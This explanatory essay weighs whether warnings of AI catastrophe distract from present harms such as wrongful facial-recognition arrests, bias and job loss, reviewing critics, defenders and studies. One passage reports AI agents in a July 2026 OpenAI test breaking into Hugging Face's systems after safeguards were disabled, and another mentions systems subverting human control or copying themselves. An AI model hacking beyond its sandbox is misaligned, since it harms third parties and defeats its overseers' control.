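# Does Talk of AI Catastrophe Crowd Out Attention to Present AI Harms?

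## The two kinds of AI risk and what crowding out would mean

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) covers two kinds of risk. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause or are starting to cause, such as discriminatory decisions, job loss, surveillance, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) and harm to children from chatbots. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. It includes existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

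In the distraction argument, critics of extinction warnings claim that talk of catastrophic or existential risk reduces the attention that present harms get. The argument doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. A person could think extinction is a real possibility and still believe that talking about it is bad for the people AI is hurting today.

### A wrongful arrest, a blocked research project and the ground between

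In July 2025 police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Her account comes from a federal lawsuit, reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). A woman had used a fake ID at several banks around Fargo. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran facial recognition software, which turned up Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead. A Fargo detective then requested a warrant without, she alleges, investigating properly. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail while the authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond she could not pay. She got out on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been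 in Tennessee during the thefts. By then she had lost her home and her car.

Fargo's lawyers deny her allegations and want the case dismissed, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). But the city's former police chief had told reporters in March that there were "investigative errors" and that police should not have used the tool. Hers is one of more than a dozen recent wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

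A case of the other kind became public in September 2026, when *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described the operations that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had disrupted since the previous December. In five of them, users hid their country while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins (Kaelber, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026). Anthropic could not tell whether the work was legitimate, since research that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. It stopped the work anyway because missing a real plot could have severe consequences, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

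Lipps can name the day of her arrest and the people she holds responsible. Any harm in the Claude cases lay in what might have followed, and specialists disagree about how much harm that was. Kaelber, who works on AI-aided bioengineering, rejects both the prediction of a civilisation-ending supervirus and the view that AI adds nothing to what experts can do. He thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but cannot invent new viruses from scratch or remove the need for laboratory supplies. Someone who shares his view would worry about catastrophic risk and say little about existential risk.

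Many risks don't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic said in September that lone individuals can now create cyber threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story published by WDBO. An attack that shuts down one clinic's computers is a present harm, while one that takes down a national power grid would be a catastrophe, but the tools and safeguards may be much the same. Job loss can also range from limited to widespread. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. They noted that economists disagree about whether widespread automation will cut employment substantially. They sort risks by cause (malicious use, malfunction, and the effects of widespread deployment),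 which avoids separating present risks from future ones. Researchers who measure attention have to make that separation, and the balance they report will depend on whether they count cyberattacks as catastrophic risks or present harms.

### How the dispute became public in 2023

Researchers had disagreed about these priorities for years. The dispute reached a wide audience on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Its most famous passage asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but it also raised propaganda and the automation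 of jobs. The letter's demands included liability for harm that AI causes and watermarks to identify synthetic media.

Objections came within days, some from people whose research the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, a former head of ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also issued a joint statement with Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, her co-authors on a well-known critique of large language models. They supported some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but also made a causal claim, that fearmongering and hype overshadowed those proposals and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).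 Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters in response that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Communications of the ACM noted at the time that Sam Altman of OpenAI had not signed the March letter.

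The sentence does not mention bias, jobs or deepfakes, though in the press release the center called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already feel. Like those focused on present harms, the organisers thought their own subject, catastrophe, was neglected. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and that they had kept the statement brief to overcome this difficulty.

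The journal *Nature* soon took the critics' side in an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) responded by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk, though he conceded that time and money are finite and that choices have to be made. According to VentureBeat, Alondra Nelson, a former adviser in the Biden White House, had already cited a working group's view in 2023 that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

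### Crowding out as a causal claim

Crowding out happens when a rise in attention to one issue causes a fall in attention to another. The distraction argument is that talk of AI catastrophe does this to present AI harms. Showing that the rise and the fall happened together is not enough to establish that one caused the other. For example, extinction warnings could multiply in the same year that interest in biased lending software fades for an unrelated reason.

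Whether present harms get too little attention is therefore a separate question from whether talk of catastrophe is the reason. The first question calls for a judgement about how bad the harms are and how much attention they deserve. If a state legislature has never debated police use of facial recognition, someone who thinks of Lipps's months in jail may well call that neglect. But the legislators may have avoided the subject because police unions opposed any limits, or because few voters raised it, and in that case they would have avoided it even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

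Attention is also not one thing. There are at least five places to measure it:

- stated concern, meaning how worried people say they are when someone asks;
- salience, meaning how high they rank an issue among all the issues they care about;
- news space;
- money and staff, in government, charities, universities and companies;
- law, from the first draft of a bill to its enforcement.

A result in one of these places may not hold in another, partly because they differ in how much room they have for competing issues. Worry has no fixed limit, so a survey respondent can give the top score to both deepfakes and engineered pandemics. In a ranking, one issue can rise only if another falls, but the one that falls may be unrelated to AI, such as immigration or the price of housing. A news bulletin has a set length, and a grant budget is fixed this year but may grow next year. Legislators have limited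 days in session, but they can put rules for chatbots and for the most capable models into a single bill.

The people whose attention might be crowded out differ as well. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis" on members of the public, who read headlines and then rated various risks, so their results are about stated concern. A minister who spends two days at a summit with the heads of AI companies is in a different position from someone reading five headlines in an online survey, and could be distracted even if the public is not. Conversely, newspapers could be full of extinction stories while a legislative committee continues work on the deepfake bill it started the year before. Timing also complicates the question, because news coverage can change within a day and a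 statute may take years.

Even within one place, the choice of measure matters. Counting AI bills, for instance, misses the attention courts give to present harms under older law. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by another man whom police had jailed after a face match, and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

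### Share, amount and the counterfactual

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from mixing up the share of attention a subject gets with the amount. Suppose a legislature introduces 90 bills on present harms and 10 on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Two years later it introduces 180 and 60. The number of bills on present harms has doubled, but their share of the total has fallen from 90% to 75%.

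| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Bills on present harms | 90 | 180 |
| Bills on frontier models | 10 | 60 |
| All AI bills | 100 | 240 |
| Share on present harms | 90% | 75% |

A critic can truthfully report that the share of bills on present harms has fallen by 15 percentage points, and a defender that the number of such bills has doubled. When the total is fixed, as in a one-hour hearing, a smaller share for present harms means less time spent on them. But when the total can grow, work on present harms can increase even as its share falls.

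The doubling does not settle the matter either. Crowding out depends on how many bills legislators would have introduced without the talk of catastrophe (the counterfactual), which the table doesn't show. If they would have introduced 200 bills on present harms instead of 180, the talk reduced the total by 20, despite the growth. If they would have introduced only 150, because extinction warnings first got them interested in AI, the talk added 30. If they would have introduced 180 anyway, it made no difference.

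Whether attention to catastrophic risk crowds out attention to present harms depends on where it would otherwise have gone. A donor who pays for research on AI and extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic preparedness or malaria nets, in which case work on biased algorithms lost nothing. A civil servant who moves from a team on hiring discrimination to a team on frontier models is a much clearer loss to work on present harms.

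The report by Bengio and colleagues shows how hard the question can be. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition dropped those four subjects when it narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, although it kept labour markets and sexual images made without consent. This looks like displacement, but some of the attention may have moved elsewhere, because the 2026 edition was meant to complement a United Nations scientific panel with a broader remit. The series also exists because governments met in 2023 at Bletchley Park, in England, to discuss the safety of frontier AI. Without that concern, the 2025 edition and its coverage of bias might not have existed.

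Experiments handle the counterfactual best, because researchers can show warnings to one randomly chosen group and compare it with a group that saw none. Nobody can assign extinction warnings at random to newspapers or parliaments. There the evidence has to come from weaker comparisons, such as trends before and after 2023, or from records of why officials dropped a particular project. With that limit in mind, these are the findings that would tell for and against the distraction argument in each place:

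| Where attention shows | Would support the distraction argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated concern | People who read extinction warnings rate bias, misinformation or job loss as less serious than similar people who did not | Their ratings of those harms hold steady or rise |
| Salience | Warnings push present harms down people's list of priorities | Present harms keep their place, or AI as a whole climbs and takes them with it |
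| News space | Outlets run fewer stories on present harms when extinction stories surge, and no other big event explains the drop | The number of such stories holds up or grows during the surge |
| Money and staff | Funders or agencies move existing budgets and people from present harms to frontier risk | Frontier work draws on new money, or on money from unrelated causes |
| Law | Legislators drop, weaken or delay rules on present harms to make room for frontier rules | Legislators pass both, or rules on present harms fail for other reasons, such as cost or industry opposition |

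## The case that extinction warnings distract

*Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of an AI doomsday is the best-known short statement of the distraction argument. The editors wrote that fearmongering about existential risk was not constructive, but that seriously discussing actual risks and acting to contain them was. Price and Connelly (2023) quoted those lines in *Nature and the Machines* to answer them.

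The journal had carried a similar complaint in 2016, when Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in a commentary, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI and its futures in the summer of 2020. The scholars complained that popular stories present AI as either a menace or a miracle cure and distract the public from what the technology can do. They said everyday stories about AI rarely get told because they are less sensational and so attract less attention and advertising money. The interviewers stressed that they had recorded what specialists believed about AI stories and had not studied the stories themselves. The interviews show that specialists were making this complaint before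 ChatGPT, but not whether it is correct.

### From Hanna and Bender to the autumn of 2026

Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily M. Bender made a longer case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in August 2023. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through software that manages workers, and the often traumatic job of labelling data so that chatbots avoid toxic output.

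In Hanna and Bender's account, the distraction starts when AI companies publish research that outsiders cannot check, such as OpenAI's reports on GPT-4, whose training data the company would not describe. People who fear extinction cite that research as a sign that all-powerful machines are coming. Regulators then turn their attention to imaginary scenarios and away from harms that scholars have documented. Their example is the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Joe Biden and made voluntary commitments on "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender called the commitments toothless and took the phrase as a hint at apocalypse. The phrase is weak evidence for that reading, since it could as easily cover fraud or bias.

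The two also made this argument in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*. According to Wink (2026) in *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”*, they argue that people who expect AI to bring abundance and people who expect it to bring catastrophe both exaggerate what it will become.

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) is the most academic version of the argument. It describes a "visibility gap" between AI's real-world consequences and speculative risks. The paper reviews 167 papers, identifies 14 categories of risk and harm, and groups them by whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world. A substantial set of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination, so researchers had not neglected present harms. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues instead faulted governments,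 which they said had favoured technical talk of safety and catastrophe over the harms in that literature at the UK's AI Safety Summit and in the G7's Hiroshima process. The review is good evidence that the research existed but much weaker evidence about governments, because it analysed academic papers and did not measure what officials discussed or what newspapers printed.

The argument became prominent again in autumn 2026. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called the result an online panic.

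Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, answered within days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepted that Coxon was probably right about what insiders think, but argued that constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse, because investors respond to each alarm by putting billions more into the companies. That is a claim about money and power, and it could be true even if present harms lost no attention.

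The science writer Philip Ball was more interested in whom the public listens to. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine *Prospect*, he complained that journalists had hardly questioned where the estimates came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is the least hostile to the warnings. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he said in an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. But he worries that this one subject leaves no room for many others, including how governments could encourage employers to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. Hanna and Bender deny that language models can reason. Mollick calls AI a superhuman researcher but still agrees with them that the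 warnings distract, which suggests that the argument does not depend on a low opinion of the technology.

### Four premises

Put together, these texts contain an argument with four premises:

1. Officials, editors, researchers and the public have only a limited amount of attention to give to AI.
2. Catastrophe is more vivid than ordinary harm, so it attracts attention more easily.
3. The two subjects compete for the same places, so attention to catastrophe comes out of what present harms would otherwise have had.
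4. The attention that present harms lose would have done more good than the attention that catastrophe gains.

If the first three claims are true, crowding out happens, but it is bad only if the fourth is also true. For example, an asteroid heading for Earth would crowd out almost every other subject, but people wouldn't call it a distraction.

Few critics argue for all four. The clearest appeal to limited attention came in a 2025 commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, which cited "increasingly limited resources" and advised policymakers and AI researchers to spend most of their time on the more urgent risks, while still understanding the existential threat. Mollick relies on the same premise when he predicts that, if panic about AI focuses on "it's going to kill us all", people won't be able to talk about anything else.

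Ball's argument relies more on the vividness of extreme predictions. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he wrote that predictions of doom or utopia will always get more clicks than a description of AI as a useful tool that also churns out slop. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) similarly says that catastrophe "sells too well". It is plausible that extreme predictions tend to attract more attention, though a wrongful arrest like that of Angela Lipps can also make a gripping story.

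The argument depends mostly on the claim that extinction risk and present harms compete for attention, which critics tend to express with a strong verb. Mollick says existential risk is "stealing" attention. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, says doomsday noise has "drowned out" many calmer predictions. Readers can't tell from either verb where the attention would otherwise have gone. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), an opponent of the claim, gives the most literal version of it in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He describes, and then rejects, the suspicion that companies talk about extinction because each inch of newspaper space it fills is an inch less for plagiarism or water use. Defenders of the warnings also reply that total interest in AI can grow.

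Critics argue for the fourth premise in different ways. Hanna and Bender argue that the trade is bad because the catastrophe is imaginary, so attention to it gains nothing. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues instead that work on present concerns also reduces long-term dangers. It says that if AI did cause millions of deaths, for instance through a fault in nuclear strike technology, the cause would more likely be a flawed and not very intelligent system than a superintelligent one.

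Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied to the one-sentence statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that the world already faced a pandemic, a war that made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and climate change. If the industry's leaders really thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they wrote, those leaders should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments, which none of them did. This argument became harder to make after September 2026, when people inside the companies were giving odds of such an outcome within the next ten years, although the companies were still building AI.

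Many critics add that the warnings serve AI companies. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, argues that executives who say their products could end humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Timnit Gebru, Bender's co-author, hears a coded message that the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if they don't. She told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the companies were "amping up this rhetoric" with share offerings and defence contracts in mind. But she also thought they were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares, which makes their motive hard to determine. Ball doubts that the warnings are purely cynical, and Marcus thinks many insiders mean them. Not all AI executives talk this way. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive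 of the AI company Cohere, said in 2023 that fear of extinction was distracting people from "real risks with this technology", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Fortune*. The distraction argument doesn't depend on motive, since a warning takes up the same amount of news coverage whether or not it is sincere.

### Four ways attention could move

Critics think extinction warnings could distract from present harms in at least four ways: by displacing worry, airtime, expertise or responsibility. Any of these could happen without the others, and each would leave different evidence.

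The claim about displaced worry is that present harms seem less serious to people when compared with extinction. According to the BMJ article, privacy hazards and misinformation "look inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation", and a reader may ask why anyone should care about biased algorithms when a robot apocalypse is on the way. To confirm the claim, researchers would need to find that people who have just read a warning rate bias or job loss as less serious than other people do. They should also ask people to choose, for example between a law on hiring software and a law on frontier models, because the comparison might affect that choice without changing the separate ratings.

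Casual observation doesn't settle whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In September 2026, at the height of the alarm, Paul Barrett, who writes on technology policy, attended a meeting between a member of Congress and her constituents in suburban New Jersey. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) writes that his neighbours asked about machines that improve themselves and take over the world, but also about data centres and the resources they use. In that group, at least, fear of a takeover had not stopped people from raising a more ordinary concern.

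One argument is that extinction warnings take up news coverage that could go to present harms. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by academic ethicists who think technology leaders are monopolising the global conversation about AI, helped by reporters who invite their predictions. Mollick sees a related gap in coverage. He says he is shocked at how rarely the press reports the views of workers and managers in companies that use AI: "It's all tech people talk."

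If outlets ran fewer stories on present harms during a surge of extinction stories, that would suggest the extinction stories were displacing them, especially if the drop was steepest at the outlets that ran the most extinction stories. The best evidence would come from editors who could name a story on a present harm that they cut to make room for one on extinction.

Extinction warnings could displace expertise by changing whom governments and journalists treat as authorities. This could matter even if public concern and the number of news stories stayed the same, and it could last longer than a shift in either, because an adviser may keep a seat for years. Hanna and Bender want policymakers to listen to scholars who study what automated systems do to poor families and to Black and Indigenous communities. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues add that the communities AI harms most have too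 little say in how it is governed. Ball quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Marcus makes the narrower point that engineers at the leading companies may know their models well without knowing much about how the rest of the world works.

On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Ringer's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) opens with a photograph of the meeting. A critic would see the briefing as a case of displaced expertise, in which talk of catastrophe leads organisers to invite executives instead of specialists in present harms. But diplomats might have invited the executives anyway because of their companies' economic weight, and inviting them excludes no one if the organisers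 can add seats. To confirm displacement, a researcher would have to compare lists of witnesses, advisers and summit guests over several years and find that specialists in discrimination or labour lost places as specialists in catastrophe gained them. It would also help to know what was discussed at the meetings, because an executive may talk about jobs, or a sociologist about extinction.

Displaced responsibility is the hardest to detect by counting, because an event can get enormous coverage without anyone being held responsible for it. The critics' main example dates from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI had built broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to test the model in a sealed environment. Many reports said the AI had "gone rogue". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ball cites, described a lapse by OpenAI, whose engineers had turned off the safeguards that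 normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. People who hear that the AI went rogue will ask how humanity can control a machine with aims of its own, whereas Mitchell's account leads them to ask who at OpenAI set up the test.

Wording can push people towards one account or the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker and can encourage readers to see intention behind the words. The paper proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich found that the report OpenAI commissioned on the July incident instead described the agents as if they were people. According to Ball, its writers called them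 "coordinators" and "recruiters", and Nerlich objected that nothing in the report framed the corporation as an investigator with norms and ethics of its own.

Others accuse the companies of deflecting attention or responsibility. Barrett calls the chief executives' warnings a "misdirection play", in which they present themselves as passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. Ringer accuses the companies of trying to "launder responsibility" for tools they created. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reproduces remarks in which Bender says the companies are telling the public to "look over here" and ignore the environmental damage and exploited labour. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says that technology leaders market their systems as superintelligent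 instead of discussing how faulty they are, and lobby for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws".

Researchers could test Gebru's charge by tracking how particular complaints are resolved. The clearest example of displaced responsibility would be legislators excusing a company from liability for what its chatbot had done to children in return for promises about catastrophic risk. It would be nearly as clear if a regulator dropped an inquiry into biased lending software after the company steered their meetings towards superintelligence. The charge would look weak if companies whose leaders warn of extinction lost lawsuits, paid damages and changed their products as often as companies whose leaders never mention it.

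## The case that the two concerns support each other, and the case for other causes

Many defenders of extinction warnings deny that present harms and catastrophe compete for attention. Someone who hears that AI could help make a biological weapon may decide that AI companies need closer oversight in general and become more willing to support rules on hiring software. A legislator who calls a first hearing on AI because of extinction warnings may learn there about wrongful arrests. If concern spreads in this way, more attention to one subject brings more attention to the other.

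Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023 with Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard, later changed his mind about whether such warnings distract from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments in 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong and had been saying so for more than a year. The experiments dealt with individual opinion, but he didn't think the warnings had distracted the advocacy groups that influence policy either. He wrote that AI ethics and AI safety groups had often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one expert's judgement, but it carries some extra weight because he used to hold the opposite view.

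The hostility between the two groups is well known. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just started working on AI safety. Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Two causes can help each other even when their supporters don't get on, but the supporters will miss chances to share evidence and political allies.

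Some organisations work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Policy Resources* (2023), a list that the institute still updates, includes two papers from July 2026, one on child safety and one on holding AI companies accountable for catastrophic harm. Even if a group worried about extinction takes up child safety because it is popular, as a critic might suspect, its fear of catastrophe would still have led it to work on a present harm.

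*We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that present harms and catastrophic risks both come mainly from the power of AI companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, and that people who worry about either should form coalitions against that power. The argument fits harms from chatbots better than it fits the arrest of Angela Lipps, whose complaint is about how police used a face match.

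### Remedies that could serve both

Time spent on a law that reduces both kinds of risk serves both concerns. An article in TIME makes this case for audits, in which independent outsiders examine how AI laboratories work. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and the article suggests they could also detect a system subverting human control or copying itself.

Auditors looking for bias and those looking for biological risk both need a legal right to examine a system and publish what they find, even though their tests differ. A bias audit compares a system's error rates across groups of people, while an audit for biological risk has specialists ask a model for help with a pathogen. A single duty to report incidents could cover both the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and a series of false facial recognition matches, if it applied to police forces as well as developers.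 Protection for whistleblowers may be the easiest remedy to share, because an engineer could use it to report either a biased lending model or a model that helps with weapons.

Liability is less suited to catastrophic risks. Lipps can sue because she survived and can name a defendant. The threat of damages may deter a company from releasing an unsafe chatbot, but no company could pay for a large enough disaster, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

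Some critics of the warnings accept that remedies overlap but draw the opposite conclusion about priorities. The Noema essay expects work on present concerns to reduce long-term dangers too, and sees no need to make extinction a global priority. The overlap doesn't settle which concern should come first. Lawmakers who start from present harms might miss dangers that no existing system has shown. Laws written with catastrophe in mind might apply only to the largest models and do nothing about a small program that screens job applicants.

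### How ordinary harms could build up to a catastrophe

On a deeper version of the complements view, present harms can themselves raise existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the idea of a risk factor, something that would not itself destroy humanity's prospects but makes such a disaster more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers. They argue that existing AI can be a risk factor, even without reaching human-level intelligence. If governments see AI as a race, for instance, they may cooperate less, skimp on safety and invest in autonomous weapons, which raises the chance of war.

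*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) turns this into a general theory. Most writing on the subject assumes a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a superintelligent system taking control. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative kind, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Hackers get into homes through mirrors and refrigerators, and people who know that AI is watching them censor what they say. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. None of this ends civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Financial markets, already unstable because of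 manipulation, collapse. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. But Covid-19 also supports the objection, because governments and economies around the world survived it. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. The paper does not estimate the scenario's probability, so it shows only that the scenario is conceivable.

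If Kasirzadeh is right, work on surveillance or deepfakes is also work on existential risk, and researchers who measure attention to each separately will sometimes count the same work twice. But Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. A biased lending program could ruin thousands of applicants without making civilisation any more fragile, and people who judged harms only by their contribution to a collapse would give those applicants low priority.

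The theory also gives the critics some support. Kasirzadeh warns that people who focus only on decisive scenarios would miss risks that build up gradually. This is close to the distraction argument, except that here the neglected harms matter partly because they could end in catastrophe.

### Testing the distraction argument premise by premise

Other defenders argue that the critics have simply not made their case. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument from articles and interviews. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

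- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they call for self-regulation;
- it leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it and whether it would cause distraction. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

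On investment, they accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that extinction talk caused this, and suggest that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush made people afraid. The timing supports them, because OpenAI released ChatGPT months before the open letters of 2023. The warnings could still have had a smaller effect by convincing a few investors that the technology was even more powerful than it looked. Their stronger argument is that critics who blame the warnings for the boom still have to explain why extra investment would distract anyone from present harms, since some of it could pay for work on those harms.

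The claim about executives is harder to dismiss. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement, and that tobacco and energy executives had great influence over policy while playing down the dangers of their products. They infer that technology executives owe their prominence to money and power. This shows that executives don't need to talk about extinction to gain access to ministers, but it doesn't rule out that such talk helps them. The list of signatories also doesn't show whom governments then consulted.

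Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies are steering the discussion, and offer two examples that point the other way. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That July, news broke that whistleblowers at OpenAI had complained to the US financial regulator about agreements that allegedly stopped staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this to mean that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment he could hardly ignore, and a company can silence its staff about present risks while its leaders speak freely about future ones.

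In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) uses the tobacco industry to argue the reverse. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future risks. Swoboda and colleagues had said that this strategy would be dangerous because frightened voters and politicians tend to want more regulation. They may be right about the outcome, but companies sometimes try strategies that fail. Internal documents or lobbying records would be better evidence than either side's reasoning about what a sensible company would do.

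Swoboda and colleagues note that Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. These are strong counterexamples to the claim that extinction talk has made politicians forget present harms. They are weaker evidence against the milder claim that politicians would have done more about those harms if they had heard less about extinction.

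The reconstruction also makes the argument easier to defeat than it needs to be, because its first premise requires all four effects when one would be enough. If extinction talk gave executives seats that specialists in discrimination would otherwise have had, it would distract from present harms even if it attracted no investment.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, but they concede that extinction talk could cause "some" distraction. In their example, someone concerned with present harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone concerned with extinction might consider that useless. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that claims of distraction are largely unsupported. That is fair to what the critics had published, since people who make a causal claim should supply the evidence for it.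 But the distraction could still be real. Swoboda and colleagues relied on news reports, well-known laws and figures for searches and funding, and did not examine witness lists, ministers' diaries or editors' decisions, where displacement would be easier to see.

### How low the bar for taking a risk seriously should be
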